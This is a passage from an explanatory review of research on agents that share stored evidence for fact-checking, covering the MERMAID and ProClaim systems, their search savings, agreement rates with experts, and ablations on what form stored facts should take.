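A general warning applies equally to true and false entries, so an agent cannot use it to decide which ones to doubt. Argha's system also records who wrote each entry and the version of the files at the time. If a file has changed since, the agent has a specific reason to check that entry.

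### Reusing the evidence instead of the conclusion

A store can also save the evidence behind a claim so that each agent can judge the claim again. The agent then avoids most of the searching without having to trust an earlier verdict.

After checking a claim, the fact-checking system MERMAID (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) files the passages it found under the people, places and things the claim mentions. When a later claim mentions one of these, the agent first receives the most relevant stored passages, then searches for more if it needs to.

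Cao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on five sets of claims. Reusing evidence cut the number of searches from 1,840 to 948. Searches fell by 76% on the set that benefited most and by 26% on a set of scientific claims, probably because those claims had less in common.

Accuracy also improved on every set, with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives true and false claims equal weight, rising by 0.02 to 0.06. These gains are small compared with the errors in the answer key. The researchers reviewed 166 disagreements between the system and the key on three of the sets, and sided with the system in about half.

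Evidence that a strong model had gathered also helped weaker ones. A small Llama model scored 0.54 when it had search tools, and 0.65 when it had no search tools but was given passages that GPT-5-mini had found. None of these tests measured what happens when the stored passages are false or out of date. An agent that judges a false passage again may well reach the same false conclusion as the first agent.

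*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what form the stored evidence should take. Its system, ProClaim, investigates one scientific claim at a time, such as whether a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. ProClaim extracts short facts from papers and stores each with its source and a label for whether it supports or contradicts the claim. The stored facts then guide its next search. They do not carry over to other claims, so the study is only indirect evidence about shared stores.

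Ai and colleagues compiled 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 73% of them. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex, which used the same underlying model and search tools, each agreed on 68%. They did better than ProClaim on two of the three biology sets but often declined to answer in nuclear physics.

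To test whether the stored facts caused the difference, the researchers varied what the model received for a sample of 200 claims. Every version in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the model had | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| ProClaim, with stored facts guiding its searches | 77% |
| An agent that searched but kept papers only in its conversation | 60% |
| The same agent with extracted facts, but no separate store | 63% |
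| ProClaim's papers, as abstracts | 65% |
| ProClaim's papers, as full text where available | 70% |
| ProClaim's extracted facts alone | 77% |

So short, labeled facts were more useful than the papers they came from, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to read. Keeping the facts in a separate store also helped the agent search.

More checking did not always improve the result. ProClaim normally stops when a small trained model classifies the evidence as sufficient, or after four rounds. When the researchers made it run all four rounds, agreement fell from 77% to 65%.

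An extracted fact can still misstate its source, and a later agent can discover this only if the store also keeps the source. Keeping both doesn't necessarily make the facts harder to use. When the model received the abstracts along with the facts, it agreed with the experts on 76% of the claims, almost the same as with the facts alone.
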